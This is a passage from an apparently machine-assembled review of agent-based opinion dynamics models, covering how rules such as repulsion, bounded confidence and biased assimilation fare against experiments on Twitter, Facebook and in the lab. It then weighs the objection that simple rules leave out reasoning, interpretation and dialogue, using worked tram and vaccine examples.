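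Identities can harden in the model while agents still meet opponents, since agents with three global contacts also have five local neighbours of any identity. But the global contacts always share the agent's identity, so the model does not show that every kind of wider contact would have the same effect. Törnberg and colleagues attribute polarization to a combination of isolation, which builds an identity, and contact, which turns it into conflict. Each agent has only one identity, so the model also cannot explain partisan sorting, in which separate identities and opinions line up behind a party. The researchers left this for future work.

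### Reposts, limited memory and real cascades

Most of these models leave out how posts spread. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno, 2025) includes this process and gives users a limited memory of the posts they have received. At each step, a randomly chosen user either creates a post with a random opinion value or takes the one at the top of their memory. They are most likely to share a post if its opinion is close to their own or very far from it. A recommendation filter then determines which followers receive the post, based on how far each follower's opinion is from the user's.

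Followers who receive the post move a fixed distance towards or away from it, and the chance of moving away is half the distance between the post and their opinion. They may also unfollow the user. The model combines repulsion with reposting and changing ties.

In one comparison with 1,000 users, opinions stayed clustered around the middle when every post was new. When nine in ten posts were reposts from memory, the users split into two opposed camps. Reposting keeps the same few opinions in circulation, without the variety that new posts add.

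Oliveira and colleagues placed users in two communities, with opinions at −1 and +1. Only 1% of ties linked the communities, and users could not unfollow each other. When users refused to share posts more than 1 away from their own opinion, both communities usually became more moderate if at least 30% of posts were new, unless the recommendation filter was very restrictive. The new posts had random opinion values, regardless of what the users who wrote them believed, so even a closed community of extremists kept receiving moderate posts. If people mostly write what they already think, new posts would probably have a much weaker moderating effect.

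The researchers also fitted the model to real cascades, meaning chains of reposts of one message. They took nearly 20,000 cascades from the Brexit debate and nearly 44,000 from Italian debates about vaccines, and searched for settings that reproduced the distribution of cascade sizes. The fit was very close for most cascades but poor for the largest ones. For Brexit, the model's proportion of cascades up to any given size differed from the real proportion by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

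The fitted settings also produced two opinion peaks in both cases. For vaccines, the model scored 0.62 on a standard index of two-peakedness, where values above 0.56 suggest two peaks. Earlier work had found 0.60 to 0.67 in the real data. This match is more persuasive than the cascade fit because the researchers had not tuned the model to match opinions. But under the best settings for vaccines, a single post moves a person's opinion by 0.72, more than a third of the whole scale. Oliveira and colleagues note that larger moves can make up for fewer simulated steps, so 0.72 may be a poor estimate of how far one post shifts a real person.

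### Which conclusions survive a change of rule

If people have a strong enough preference for replacing contacts who disagree with contacts who agree, the network tends to divide, whether opinions change through copying, bounded confidence or reinforcement. The number of groups is much less certain. It depends on the range of opinions at the start, how much disagreement people accept, and whether they can find like-minded people outside their own circle. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) found that even Holme and Newman's single threshold depends on where the moved ties go, by studying a version that doesn't require the new contact to agree.

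Unfollowing people who disagree does not always polarize a population. *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics* (Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla, 2023) uses the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and removes ties more often between people who disagree. The population became highly polarized when friend-of-friend ties replaced the lost ones, but not when random ties did. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, random replacements were enough to produce polarization. A likely reason is that under bounded confidence, a new contact with a distant opinion has no influence before the user drops them. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, every new contact has some influence, so random ties keep bringing people's opinions closer together.

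The effect of personalized feeds varies even more. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) added a preference for similar partners to a bounded-confidence model and found more division. But Baumann and colleagues cite earlier models with repulsion in which homophily can reduce polarization. Mäs and Bischofberger, as reviewed in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, also found that the effect of personalization depends largely on the opinion rule. The effect depends on the network as well. In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, filtering could create echo chambers where people's contacts overlapped, but compact groups rarely formed otherwise.

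To predict how a recommendation algorithm affects opinions, researchers therefore need to know how people respond to the posts they see, as well as who follows whom. The evidence on how people respond is weaker. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review, found stronger evidence that recommendations affect what people see than that they affect attitudes, and the YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found little short-term change in attitudes.

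## 2016 to 2026: testing the rules against people

Researchers can test an opinion rule on individuals or on groups. In an individual test, they show a person an opinion or an argument and measure how the person's opinion changes. In a group test, they compare a population's opinions with those in a simulation, or change what many people see and look for a difference in attitudes.

### Influence between two strangers

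The two laboratory experiments in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* tested whether distance or dislike causes repulsion among students at the University of Groningen. In the first, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. A computer then showed them another person's opinion on one issue, and nothing else about that person, and asked for their own opinion again. Each student did this seven to nine times, with a new person and issue each time.

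On average, students moved further towards opinions that were further from their own. The fitted curve implies a move of about 10 points towards someone 50 points away, and 17 points towards someone 80 points away. Most moves away from the other person's opinion came from students who already nearly agreed with it and had almost no room to move closer.

Random variation in people's answers could exaggerate this attraction. Someone who answers 95 and then 90 for no particular reason will seem to have moved towards anyone lower on the scale. But under Flache and Macy's simplified rule, two people 60 points apart on this scale each move 3 points away from the other. The students moved about 13 points closer, so for the rule to hold, random variation would have to account for about 16 points. That is unlikely, since about half of the answers across the two experiments didn't change at all.

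In the second experiment, researchers paired 100 students with live partners and tried to make some of them dislike each other. These students learned, for example, that their partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them a stigmatizing message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 33.0% moved towards it and 8.7% moved away, compared with 34.7% and 7.4% when the researchers had not tried to create dislike. But the average partner rating fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, still on the positive side of neutral. The experiments are better evidence against repulsion from distant opinions than against repulsion from people one dislikes.

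The results also fit poorly with bounded confidence, which assumes that people ignore distant opinions. In the second experiment, students kept their opinion about 75% of the time when the other opinion was already close to theirs, and about half the time when it was a medium or large distance away. The difference between medium and large distances was not significant.

Other experiments suggest that confidence matters more than the distance between opinions. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022) describes a 2015 study by Chacoma and Zanette in which people stated an opinion and how sure they were of it, then saw someone else's. Most often they kept their own opinion, less often they compromised, and least often they adopted the other person's. They were more likely to keep their own when they were more confident than the other person, but the distance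 between the opinions had no significant effect on their response. A 2016 experiment with 861 people found a similar mix of responses. Peralta and colleagues count the 2015 study as partial support for bounded confidence, but it fits better with Deffuant and Amblard's later model, in which more certain agents have more influence.

With yes-or-no opinions, the equivalent question is how the chance of switching depends on the share of other people who disagree. The evidence conflicts. In one theory, the first few dissenters have the most influence and each additional one adds less, while in another, people switch only when nearly everyone around them disagrees. Peralta and colleagues point out that experiments on the first theory use topics on which participants have no strong opinion, while those on the second use participants who already have one. In simulations, the first theory's rule lets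 both opinions coexist, and the second's leads to consensus or polarization.

If people usually respond to strangers as the Groningen students did, echo chambers would preserve disagreement by keeping out opinions that would reduce it. But the students probably assumed that the other person was also a student, and they saw no party labels, whereas political opponents usually know which side the other is on when they meet. Takács and colleagues left out group membership on purpose, because many repulsion models also leave it out.

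### Paying people to follow the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of exposure to opposing political views on Twitter. The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without revealing its politics. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Before and after, participants answered ten questions about policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

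Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. For the 53 Republicans who could answer every weekly question about the account's messages, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. That estimate assumes that these 53 people account for the whole difference between the groups, so it doesn't show that reading more messages had a larger effect.

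Repulsion predicts the Republicans' shift, but biased assimilation could also explain it if Republicans found fault with the liberal messages and became more convinced of their own position. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They add that participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the women and members of minorities whose messages the liberal account reposted. The messages also came from prominent figures and organizations, which are more polarized than ordinary voters.

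A two-month experiment on Facebook seems to contradict this result. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, people who saw news from the opposing side became less affectively polarized. Both findings could be true, since the Twitter study measured opinions on policy and the Facebook study measured dislike. The sources also differed, since the Facebook study used only news outlets.

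The Twitter experiment is evidence against the idea that exposing people in an echo chamber to opposing views is enough to moderate them. It can't show whether the echo chamber had made them more extreme.

### Arguments about energy

Biased assimilation depends on people judging evidence by whether it fits their existing views. In *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) estimated the strength of this bias from an online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Participants rated six ways of generating electricity on a nine-point scale. They then read seven arguments for and seven against one of the six, judged how persuasive each argument was, and gave their ratings again.

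People found arguments for their own side more persuasive, and this tendency grew with the strength of their opinion. But a person can find an argument weak without becoming more extreme, so the researchers needed a model to connect the two. In their model, an agent can accept up to four arguments for a technology and four against it. Its opinion o is the number it accepts in favour minus the number it accepts against, which gives a nine-point scale from −4 to +4. When the agent hears an argument it has not yet accepted, it accepts it with probability

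1 / (1 + e^(−βo)) for an argument in favour

1 / (1 + e^(βo)) for an argument against

The number β is the strength of the bias. If β is 0, the agent accepts half of all new arguments, whichever side they support.

Suppose an agent has an opinion of +2 and accepts three of the four arguments in favour and one of the four against. If it hears all eight, one argument in favour and three against are new to it.

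| Bias β | Chance of accepting a new argument in favour | Chance of accepting a new argument against | Expected change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 − 1.50 = −1.00 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 0.69 − 0.93 = −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 17% | 0.83 − 0.50 = +0.33 |

Balanced information has a moderating effect because people have already accepted most of the arguments for their own side. A strong enough bias outweighs this effect. If all combinations of arguments that give the same opinion are equally likely, the expected change is

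2 tanh(βo/2) − o/2

For opinions near 0, this is approximately (β − ½) × o, so opinions move back towards neutral when β is below ½, and mild opinions become stronger when it is above ½.

The value that best fitted the participants' actual changes was about 0.5, almost exactly at the boundary. It was clearly lower for gas and biomass and higher for coal, solar, and both onshore and offshore wind. Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether balanced arguments make people more extreme, and Banisch and Shamon suggest that the answer depends on the strength of the bias on each topic. For all six technologies, a model with some bias fitted better than one with no bias, which is what Mäs and Flache assumed in their original model of argument exchange.

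In simulated groups whose members talked to each other at random, a weak bias led everyone to support the same side, while a strong bias split the group into two opposed camps. These camps lasted exponentially longer as the bias increased. Polarization in this model therefore doesn't require an echo chamber, although it could occur with a weaker bias when members preferred to talk to others like them.

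The experiment supports the model's account of how individuals respond, but not yet its predictions for groups, because participants only read arguments and never spoke to each other. They gave their second rating almost immediately, so the changes may not have lasted. They were also volunteers from an online panel and did not represent the German population.

### Changing what people see on Facebook

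A more direct test of whether echo chambers cause polarization is to weaken real ones. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) did this in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, which could not block the results.

They first measured what American users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Most of this content was not about politics, which made up only about 7% of the median user's feed.

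For three months around the 2020 presidential election, the researchers moved posts from like-minded sources lower in some users' feeds. The sample was 23,377 people who had agreed to take part, and about half got the altered feed.

| Share of the feed | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources with no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |

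The altered feed had no measurable effect on any of the eight main attitudes in the study, including affective polarization and how extreme people's views were. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views. People with the altered feed did become more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

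This is strong evidence that echo chambers on Facebook did not have a large effect on these attitudes over three months. The YouTube experiments described in the previous section also found little short-term change. But adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, and Nyhan and colleagues did not test this for ethical reasons. Three months may also be too short to undo any effect of the years many participants had already spent on Facebook.

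The experiment also can't measure effects that spread from person to person. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so nearly all of the participants' friends still had their usual feeds. In Chitra and Musco's model, the algorithm changes everyone's feed at once, and each person who changes their mind then influences others. To test this, researchers would have to alter the feeds of whole communities and compare them with other communities.

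People also shape their own feeds by choosing their contacts. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a field experiment in which automated accounts followed randomly assigned users. Some accounts appeared to share the user's politics, some to oppose them, and others were neutral. The study identifies blocking as a cause of the separation between the parties. This supports the assumption in Sasahara and colleagues' model that users cut ties with people they disagree with, but not its assumption that the remaining ties change users' opinions.

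### Fitting models to whole populations

Many researchers instead test a model by searching for settings that reproduce the opinions of a real population. In *The drivers of online polarization*, Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022) did this for debates about vaccines on Facebook and abortion on Twitter, and for discussions of news and politics on Reddit and Gab. They compared Baumann and colleagues' model, de Arruda and colleagues' model of posts and feed filtering, and a model of their own.

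Their own model is a variant of bounded confidence in which an algorithm shows users only those contacts whose opinions fall within a certain range. The range can be shifted towards the end of the scale that the user already leans to, which draws users towards the extremes. The algorithm also strengthens users' ties to the contacts it shows them and weakens their other ties.

The researchers ran this model with 900 combinations of settings and, for each platform, looked for the combination that came closest to the real distribution of users' opinions and their contacts' opinions. No model fitted all four platforms well. Baumann and colleagues' model, for example, did well elsewhere but could not reproduce the extreme division in the Facebook debate about vaccines.

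Each of the three models fitted almost equally well with many different settings. Some of these settings described the starting opinions, which the researchers had not observed. On Reddit and Gab, the fit of their own model depended mostly on these starting opinions. A model can fit well if its agents start with roughly the right opinions and then change them little, so the fit is only weak evidence for the rule. Valensise and colleagues suggest that platforms could control polarization by changing how strongly the algorithm adjusts users' ties, but a single snapshot cannot show that such an algorithm caused the polarization.

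In a second paper, *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), Banisch and Shamon made the test more demanding by estimating the bias β in two ways. Changes in individual participants' ratings had given values between about 0.25 and 0.7, depending on the technology. For the other estimate, they simulated 500 agents who heard arguments from each other and from an unbiased outside source, and searched for the settings that best matched participants' opinions before the experiment. The best fits were nearly perfect and again required a moderate bias. Gas and biomass had the lowest values in both estimates, but the order of the other four technologies differed.

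The agreement between the two estimates is better evidence than either alone, but it is not evidence about polarization, because none of the six technologies had divided people into two camps. Most participants opposed coal and supported wind, solar and biomass, while opinions on gas were spread widely around neutral. Banisch and Shamon note that few real topics show the two opposed camps that most models produce.

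A rule can fit data from very different systems. In the voter model, each agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour. According to Peralta and colleagues, this rule can reproduce how vote shares varied across American counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Researchers have used a version in which agents also switch opinions at random to explain election results in Lithuania, prices in financial markets, how people choose restaurants and how ants find food. Ants and voters may both copy in some way, but the fit can't show why they do.

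### Three rules for one distribution

Suppose a survey finds half of a population at −1 and the other half at +1. At least three of the rules from earlier sections could have produced this result, each from a different start:

- **Repulsion.** Two camps start at −0.6 and +0.6 and keep meeting.
- **Argument exchange.** Everyone starts at 0 but strongly prefers to talk to people with similar opinions.
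- **Biased assimilation.** Two camps with a bias of 2 start at −0.2 and +0.2 and receive balanced information.

All three rules fit the final survey equally well, so a better measure of fit would not help to choose between them, but an earlier survey might. If it had found everyone at 0, only argument exchange, of these three rules, could explain the split. If it had found two camps at −0.6 and +0.6, any of the three could explain it.

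The rules' predictions differ much more for a single encounter. Suppose someone's opinion is +0.6. In the argument model, they remember eight arguments for their position and two against. Under biased assimilation, the bias is 2, and they give the new information as much weight as their own opinion.

| What the person encounters | Repulsion | Argument exchange | Biased assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|
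| A stranger's opinion of −0.6, without reasons | Moves to 0.66 | No change | No change |
| A stranger's opinion of +0.6, without reasons | No change | No change | Moves to 0.73 |
| A new argument for their side, from someone who is also at +0.6 | No change | Moves to 0.8 or stays at 0.6 | Moves to 0.76 |
| Equal numbers of new arguments for and against | No prediction | Moves towards 0 on average | Moves to 0.67 |

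To tell the rules apart, researchers would therefore need to know each person's opinion before and after an encounter, which opinion or arguments they heard, and which arguments they already knew. They would also need to assign the encounters at random. Otherwise, people who become more extreme after talking to extremists may have sought out those conversations because their opinions were already changing.

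The Groningen experiments already tested the first encounter in the table, and people moved towards the stranger, which none of the three rules predicts with these settings. Biased assimilation can allow for this, because a person with a bias below 2 moves towards someone with exactly the opposite opinion. The energy experiment resembled the last encounter, and its results varied by topic. One person may also follow more than one rule, or different people may follow different rules, in which case an average over all participants could hide a minority who are repelled.

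### Turning answers into numbers

Even good data on individuals need converting before a model can use them. A survey might offer five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while the model needs a number between −1 and +1. The answers only have an order, so spacing them evenly, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

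The spacing between answers can reverse a model's prediction. With even spacing, someone who agrees and someone who disagrees are exactly 1 apart, so under Flache and Macy's simplified rule they have no effect on each other. If the researcher instead places the two answers at 0.4 and −0.4, the rule predicts that the two people will move closer together, while at 0.6 and −0.6 it predicts that they will move apart.

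The number of possible answers also matters. Suppose a bounded-confidence model has a confidence threshold of 0.3. On the five-point scale, neighbouring answers are 0.5 apart, so people are influenced only by those who gave the same answer, and nobody's opinion ever changes. On an 11-point scale, such as the European Social Survey's, neighbouring answers are 0.2 apart, so people who gave neighbouring answers can influence each other.

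Respondents may also understand a scale differently from the researcher. The middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, which nobody can choose. *Opinion dynamics* notes that many people seem to treat 5 as the middle when they place themselves between left and right, so a model would count some centrists as leaning slightly left. People may also express more extreme or more cautious opinions than they hold. This especially affects studies that estimate opinions from social media posts, which record only what people were willing to say in public.

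Banisch and Shamon avoided part of the difficulty by giving their model the same nine-point scale as their survey. They still had to assume that each step on the scale corresponds to one argument, although participants read 14 arguments and could accept any number of them.

### How often modellers test their models

Most opinion models have never been tested this way. Peralta and colleagues found that relatively few empirical studies existed in 2022, a shortage reviewers had noted more than a decade earlier. Peralta and colleagues attribute it partly to a lack of data, since surveys are small and election results provide little information about individuals. Another possible reason, they suggest, is that many modellers come from statistical physics, where theorists can rely on established laws and plenty of experiments by other people.

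They defend untested models by arguing that models have uses besides prediction. Even with unrealistic agents, a simple model can show whether a theory is consistent, or what would follow if its assumptions were true. Mäs and Flache, for example, didn't need data to show that a population can split into opposed camps without repulsion.

This defence is much weaker when modellers give advice. For example, the predicted effect of personalized feeds depends on the rule the agents follow, and Banisch and Shamon consider this a major obstacle to basing policy on simulations. A modeller who recommends a change to a platform is predicting how its users will respond, and needs evidence that they respond as the agents do.

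## The objection that simple rules leave out reasoning, interpretation and dialogue

A rule could pass every test in the previous section and still poorly explain how people change their minds. It might correctly predict that someone's opinion moves from 0.6 to 0.5 after a conversation without representing anything that either person said. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) give this as a reason to replace rules with language-model agents. They write that simple decision rules limit the ability of agent-based models "to represent reasoning, interpretive processes, and dialogue".

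The objection combines three claims: that agents following simple rules don't weigh reasons, that they all interpret a message the same way, and that they can't ask questions, reply or come up with new arguments. These claims need separate answers because modellers have made much more progress on reasoning and interpretation than on dialogue.

### An old dispute about simplicity

Larooij and Törnberg support the objection by citing two general books, Byrne and Callaghan's *Complexity Theory and the Social Sciences* and Marres's *Digital Sociology*. Both discuss how to study society, and neither tests opinion models. They also cite a review article by Pachucki and Breiger for the related point that online politics depends on culture as well as on who is connected to whom. In their own review of language-model simulations, Larooij and Törnberg state the objection more fully, arguing that modellers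 describe their agents as intelligent and adaptive, but most agents follow a few "if-then" statements and have no memories or stories.

Modellers had already argued about how simple a model should be. Many followed the engineering maxim "Keep it simple, stupid" (KISS), starting with the simplest possible model and adding detail only when forced to. *From KISS to KIDS* (Edmonds and Moss, 2005) proposed the reverse under the slogan "Keep it Descriptive Stupid" (KIDS). In this approach, modellers start with whatever the evidence suggests, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplify only when the model and the evidence justify it.

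Their example was a simulation of how households influence each other's water use. *Sociology and simulation*, a paper from the same period that also models water use, proposes checking that such a model's agents match accounts of how individuals behave and that its totals match aggregate data. Researchers can check an opinion rule against aggregate data, but it is hard to compare a weighted average with someone's account of why they changed their mind.

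The physicist Pawel Sobkowicz made a similar complaint about opinion models in particular. In *Modelling Opinion Formation with Physics Tools* (2009), he hoped that nobody really believed people were "mindless cellular automata". When he reviewed one manuscript and asked for a closer connection to observed behaviour, the researchers deleted its few references to society and wrote that they studied the model because it was interesting.

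Sobkowicz preferred simple models of specific, real situations because, beyond a certain complexity, a model is as hard to understand as the society it represents. By 2020, however, Sobkowicz had listed many things that opinion models barely covered, including trust, the stories people use to make sense of events, and motivated reasoning (finding justifications for what one already wants to believe).

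### Weighing reasons

Under an averaging rule, people's reasons don't affect how much they influence others. Suppose Alice strongly supports a new tram line, with an opinion of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bob is at 0.6. If Alice gives both opinions equal weight, she moves to 0.8, whether Bob is worried about taxes, worried about noise, or has no particular worry.

Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026), in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, gave their agents reasons as well as opinions. The agents hold beliefs about three propositions: the city builds the tram, traffic jams are low, and taxes are low. Each can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and a belief rules some of them out. For example, if Alice believes that a tram would reduce traffic jams, she rules out both combinations that have a tram and heavy traffic.

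The agents also have values, which give each combination a score. In the study, this score is equivalent to four points for a tram, two for low traffic and one for low taxes, divided by seven. An agent judges the tram by averaging the scores of the combinations that include a tram and that its beliefs still allow.

Now Bob tells Alice that a tram would raise taxes. Alice adds this to the earlier belief, and the only remaining combination with a tram has low traffic and high taxes. It scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If Alice weights this score and the previous opinion of 1 equally, the new opinion is about 0.93. Bob's reason has much less effect than Bob's number would have had, because Alice cares more about traffic than taxes.

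Someone with other values would respond differently. Suppose Carl also believes that a tram would reduce traffic but gives four points to low taxes, two to low traffic and one to the tram. Bob's news lowers the tram's score from 0.71 to 0.43 for Carl, but only from 0.93 to 0.86 for Alice. The rule can therefore represent one argument persuading two people to different degrees. Kataoka and colleagues did not use this possibility, because they gave all their agents the same fixed values.

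Opinions can also influence beliefs. If Alice hears only Bob's opinion and moves her own to 0.8, her old beliefs no longer justify it. She then adopts the beliefs that best justify the new opinion and, if several sets do so equally well, the set most similar to her old beliefs. She ends up believing that a tram would reduce traffic if taxes are low but might not if they are high. This resembles motivated reasoning, which is on Sobkowicz's list of omissions, because Alice has learned nothing about traffic and has only found a justification for an opinion that came from Bob.

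Kataoka and colleagues tested how such reasoning affects echo chambers in a model with 100 agents who could replace contacts they disagreed with, as in Sasahara and colleagues' model of unfollowing. They counted a connected group as an echo chamber if at most half of its members' ties led outside it, its members agreed almost exactly, and the largest disagreement in the group had never grown. The table shows the average number of echo chambers at the end and the share of agents in them.

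| What agents exchanged | Opinion echo chambers | Belief echo chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 1.71 (97.2% of agents) | Not applicable |
| Beliefs only | Not applicable | 1.91 (70.9%) |
| Both, without keeping them coherent | 2.59 (85.7%) | 2.41 (67.0%) |
| Both, keeping them coherent | 1.97 (19.3%) | 2.85 (69.5%) |

In their original conference paper, Kataoka and colleagues reported that coherence increased both opinion and belief echo chambers. They later found a mistake in the code that checked whether disagreement had grown, and the corrected results from November 2026 support the claim only for beliefs. In 1,400 matched pairs of runs, coherence reduced the number of opinion echo chambers in 64% of pairs and increased the number of belief echo chambers in 47%.

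When agents exchange both opinions and beliefs, they listen only to contacts who are close to them on both. This gives them more grounds for ignoring each other, which tends to produce more groups under any bounded-confidence rule. The measure also counts a population in full agreement as one large echo chamber, so more echo chambers can mean less conformity. Finding more echo chambers in such a model therefore does not show that giving people reasons divides them.

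The share of agents in opinion echo chambers may have fallen so steeply, from 85.7% to 19.3%, partly because the definition is strict. Two agents with the same opinion but different beliefs can move apart when each adjusts their opinion to fit their beliefs. If that increases the largest disagreement in their group even once, the group no longer counts as an echo chamber, however closely its members agree at the end.

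Other rules let agents check what they hear. Kataoka and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Tang and colleagues in which agents learn from their own limited experience and adopt a neighbour's beliefs only if those beliefs fit that experience better. Some rules therefore do let agents weigh reasons, although most of the rules in earlier sections do not. This does not show that people weigh reasons in any of these ways, and Kataoka and colleagues tested their rule only in simulations.

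### One notice, two readings

The meaning of a message often depends on what people think of its source. Sobkowicz notes that opponents of vaccination portray doctors and scientists as servants of the government or the pharmaceutical industry, and treat attempts to silence them as proof that they are right. A message against their view can therefore strengthen it.

Suppose Fay and Gus both think there is a 50% chance that a new vaccine is safe. They see a notice that a platform has removed a video about the vaccine's dangers at the request of health officials. Fay concludes that the video was probably false, while Gus concludes that the officials probably have something to hide.

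A rule that uses only a person's opinion and the position of the message cannot produce this difference. Fay and Gus are both at 0.5 and the message is at 1, so the rule has the same effect on both. If a modeller made Gus reject distant opinions, as in Jager and Amblard's model, Gus would also reject a trusted friend's claim that the vaccine is safe, because that message is at 1 too.

The rule therefore needs to know who sent a message and how much each person trusts that source. One option is a separate weight for each source, which can be negative, like the hostile ties in Macy and colleagues' model:

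new opinion = old opinion + weight × (message − old opinion)

With weights of 0.48 for Fay and −0.36 for Gus, one notice moves Fay to 0.74 and Gus to 0.32. After three notices, however, Gus would be at about −0.26, which is impossible for a probability. The weights also don't explain why the two react differently.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a better account. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Fay and Gus agree on how officials behave:

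| | Chance of removal if the vaccine is safe | Chance of removal if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest officials | 80% | 20% |
| Officials who cover up dangers | 20% | 80% |

They disagree only about whether the officials are honest. Fay thinks there is a 90% chance that they are, and Gus thinks there is a 20% chance. For Fay, the chance of seeing the notice is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the vaccine is safe and 0.26 if it is dangerous. For Gus, the figures are 0.32 and 0.68. Since both started at even odds, Fay now thinks the vaccine is 74% likely to be safe, and Gus 32%.

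If more notices follow and both treat each one as separate evidence, they continue to move apart:

| Notices seen | Fay's probability that the vaccine is safe | Gus's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 24% |
| 3 | 89% | 21% |
| Limit | 90% | 20% |

Both people calculate correctly. The notices fit two explanations equally well: the vaccine is safe and the officials are honest, or the vaccine is dangerous and the officials are covering it up. They make every other explanation less likely but favor neither of these two. Each person's trust in the officials therefore stays the same no matter how many notices they see, and their probability that the vaccine is safe approaches that level of trust.

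Evidence from another source can change Gus's view of both the vaccine and the officials. Suppose that after three notices, a friend who is a nurse tells Gus that the vaccine is safe, and Gus thinks the friend is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Gus's probability that the vaccine is safe rises from 21% to 70%. Gus's trust in the officials also rises, from 20% to 66%, because if the vaccine is safe, the officials who removed the videos are much more likely to be honest. If Gus had never seen the notices, the nurse's message would not have changed Gus's trust in the officials.

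To capture this, a model must represent how an agent's beliefs are connected. One number for the agent's opinion of the vaccine and another for its trust would not be enough, because the nurse's message also changes how the agent interprets the earlier notices.

The example shows that agents can polarize while following Bayes' theorem exactly, but not that real vaccine sceptics think like Gus. The modeller also did much of the interpretation by deciding in advance that there were only two kinds of officials and how often each would remove a video, so Gus can't consider whether an automated filter removed the video by mistake. Sobkowicz adds that the same person may judge an argument differently after an illness in the family, which would require the agent's assumptions to change with its circumstances.

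### Questions and new arguments

In most opinion models, one agent reveals an opinion or an argument, the other changes its opinion or keeps it, and the encounter ends. Even in argument-exchange models, the speaker passes on a random argument from a fixed stock, regardless of what the listener already knows or wants to know.

A modeller could add a simple form of question and answer. Alice might ask Bob which belief most lowers his opinion of the tram, and Bob might answer with the one about taxes. This question would tell Kataoka and colleagues' agents nothing new because, unlike people, who ask questions partly because they cannot read each other's minds, agents who listen to each other can read each other's complete beliefs.

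New arguments are harder to include. Suppose someone replies to Bob that a national grant would pay for the tram, so local taxes need not rise. If Carl accepts this and drops the belief about taxes, his score for the tram goes back up from 0.43 to 0.71, while Alice's goes up only from 0.86 to 0.93. The reply could turn opponents who worry about taxes into supporters. But the agents have no proposition about grants, so none of them could make this argument unless the modeller had thought of it first.

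Each added proposition makes the model much larger. Three propositions have eight combinations of true and false, and an agent can hold any of 255 consistent sets of beliefs. A fourth proposition raises this to 65,535, and a fifth to more than four billion. The modeller must also decide how each new proposition relates to people's values. Even with a long list of propositions, agents cannot produce arguments that nobody programmed.

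The objection is hardest to answer with a better rule when it concerns new ideas. Bayesian agents can revise the probability of every explanation they have, and coherent agents can make their beliefs fit together, but neither can come up with an explanation or belief that is missing from the model.

### When the missing detail matters

A model that leaves out reasoning, interpretation and dialogue can still be useful for some purposes. In *Different Modelling Purposes*, Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers should judge a model by its purpose. They give the example of a forest, where a model for estimating timber would differ from one for studying biodiversity. Similarly, a model built only to show that opposed camps can form may not need agents that understand arguments.

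Simple rules also make it easier to find out why a model produced a result. The proof that averaging cannot create extremes takes only a few lines because the rule has few terms. Sasahara and colleagues could turn off unfollowing and see what remained. In *Why Sociology Should Use Agent Based Modelling*, Chattoe-Brown (2013) uses Schelling's model, whose agents do not think, to argue more broadly that agent-based models help sociologists understand social causes.

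The cause of a result is harder to find in a descriptive model. Each of its many details may match some evidence, but as Edmonds and colleagues point out, that does not show which of them produced the result. They suggest building the detailed model first and trying to approximate it with simpler ones. If a simpler model gives the same group outcome, the details it leaves out were not needed for that outcome. This combines the two strategies, because the detailed model provides the outcome that the simpler ones must reproduce.

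Sobkowicz's favourite example of a successful simple model is Simkin's model of scientific citations. It assumes that scientists cite papers at random, without necessarily reading them, although choosing what to cite should involve reading and judgement. The model still closely reproduced how citations are distributed among papers. It cannot explain why a particular scientist cited a particular paper, but the overall distribution may not depend on these individual reasons.

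People's opinions can also change without any exchange of reasons. The Groningen students saw only a number from a stranger, and on average they moved towards it. For brief encounters like this, a rule that ignores arguments may not leave out much.

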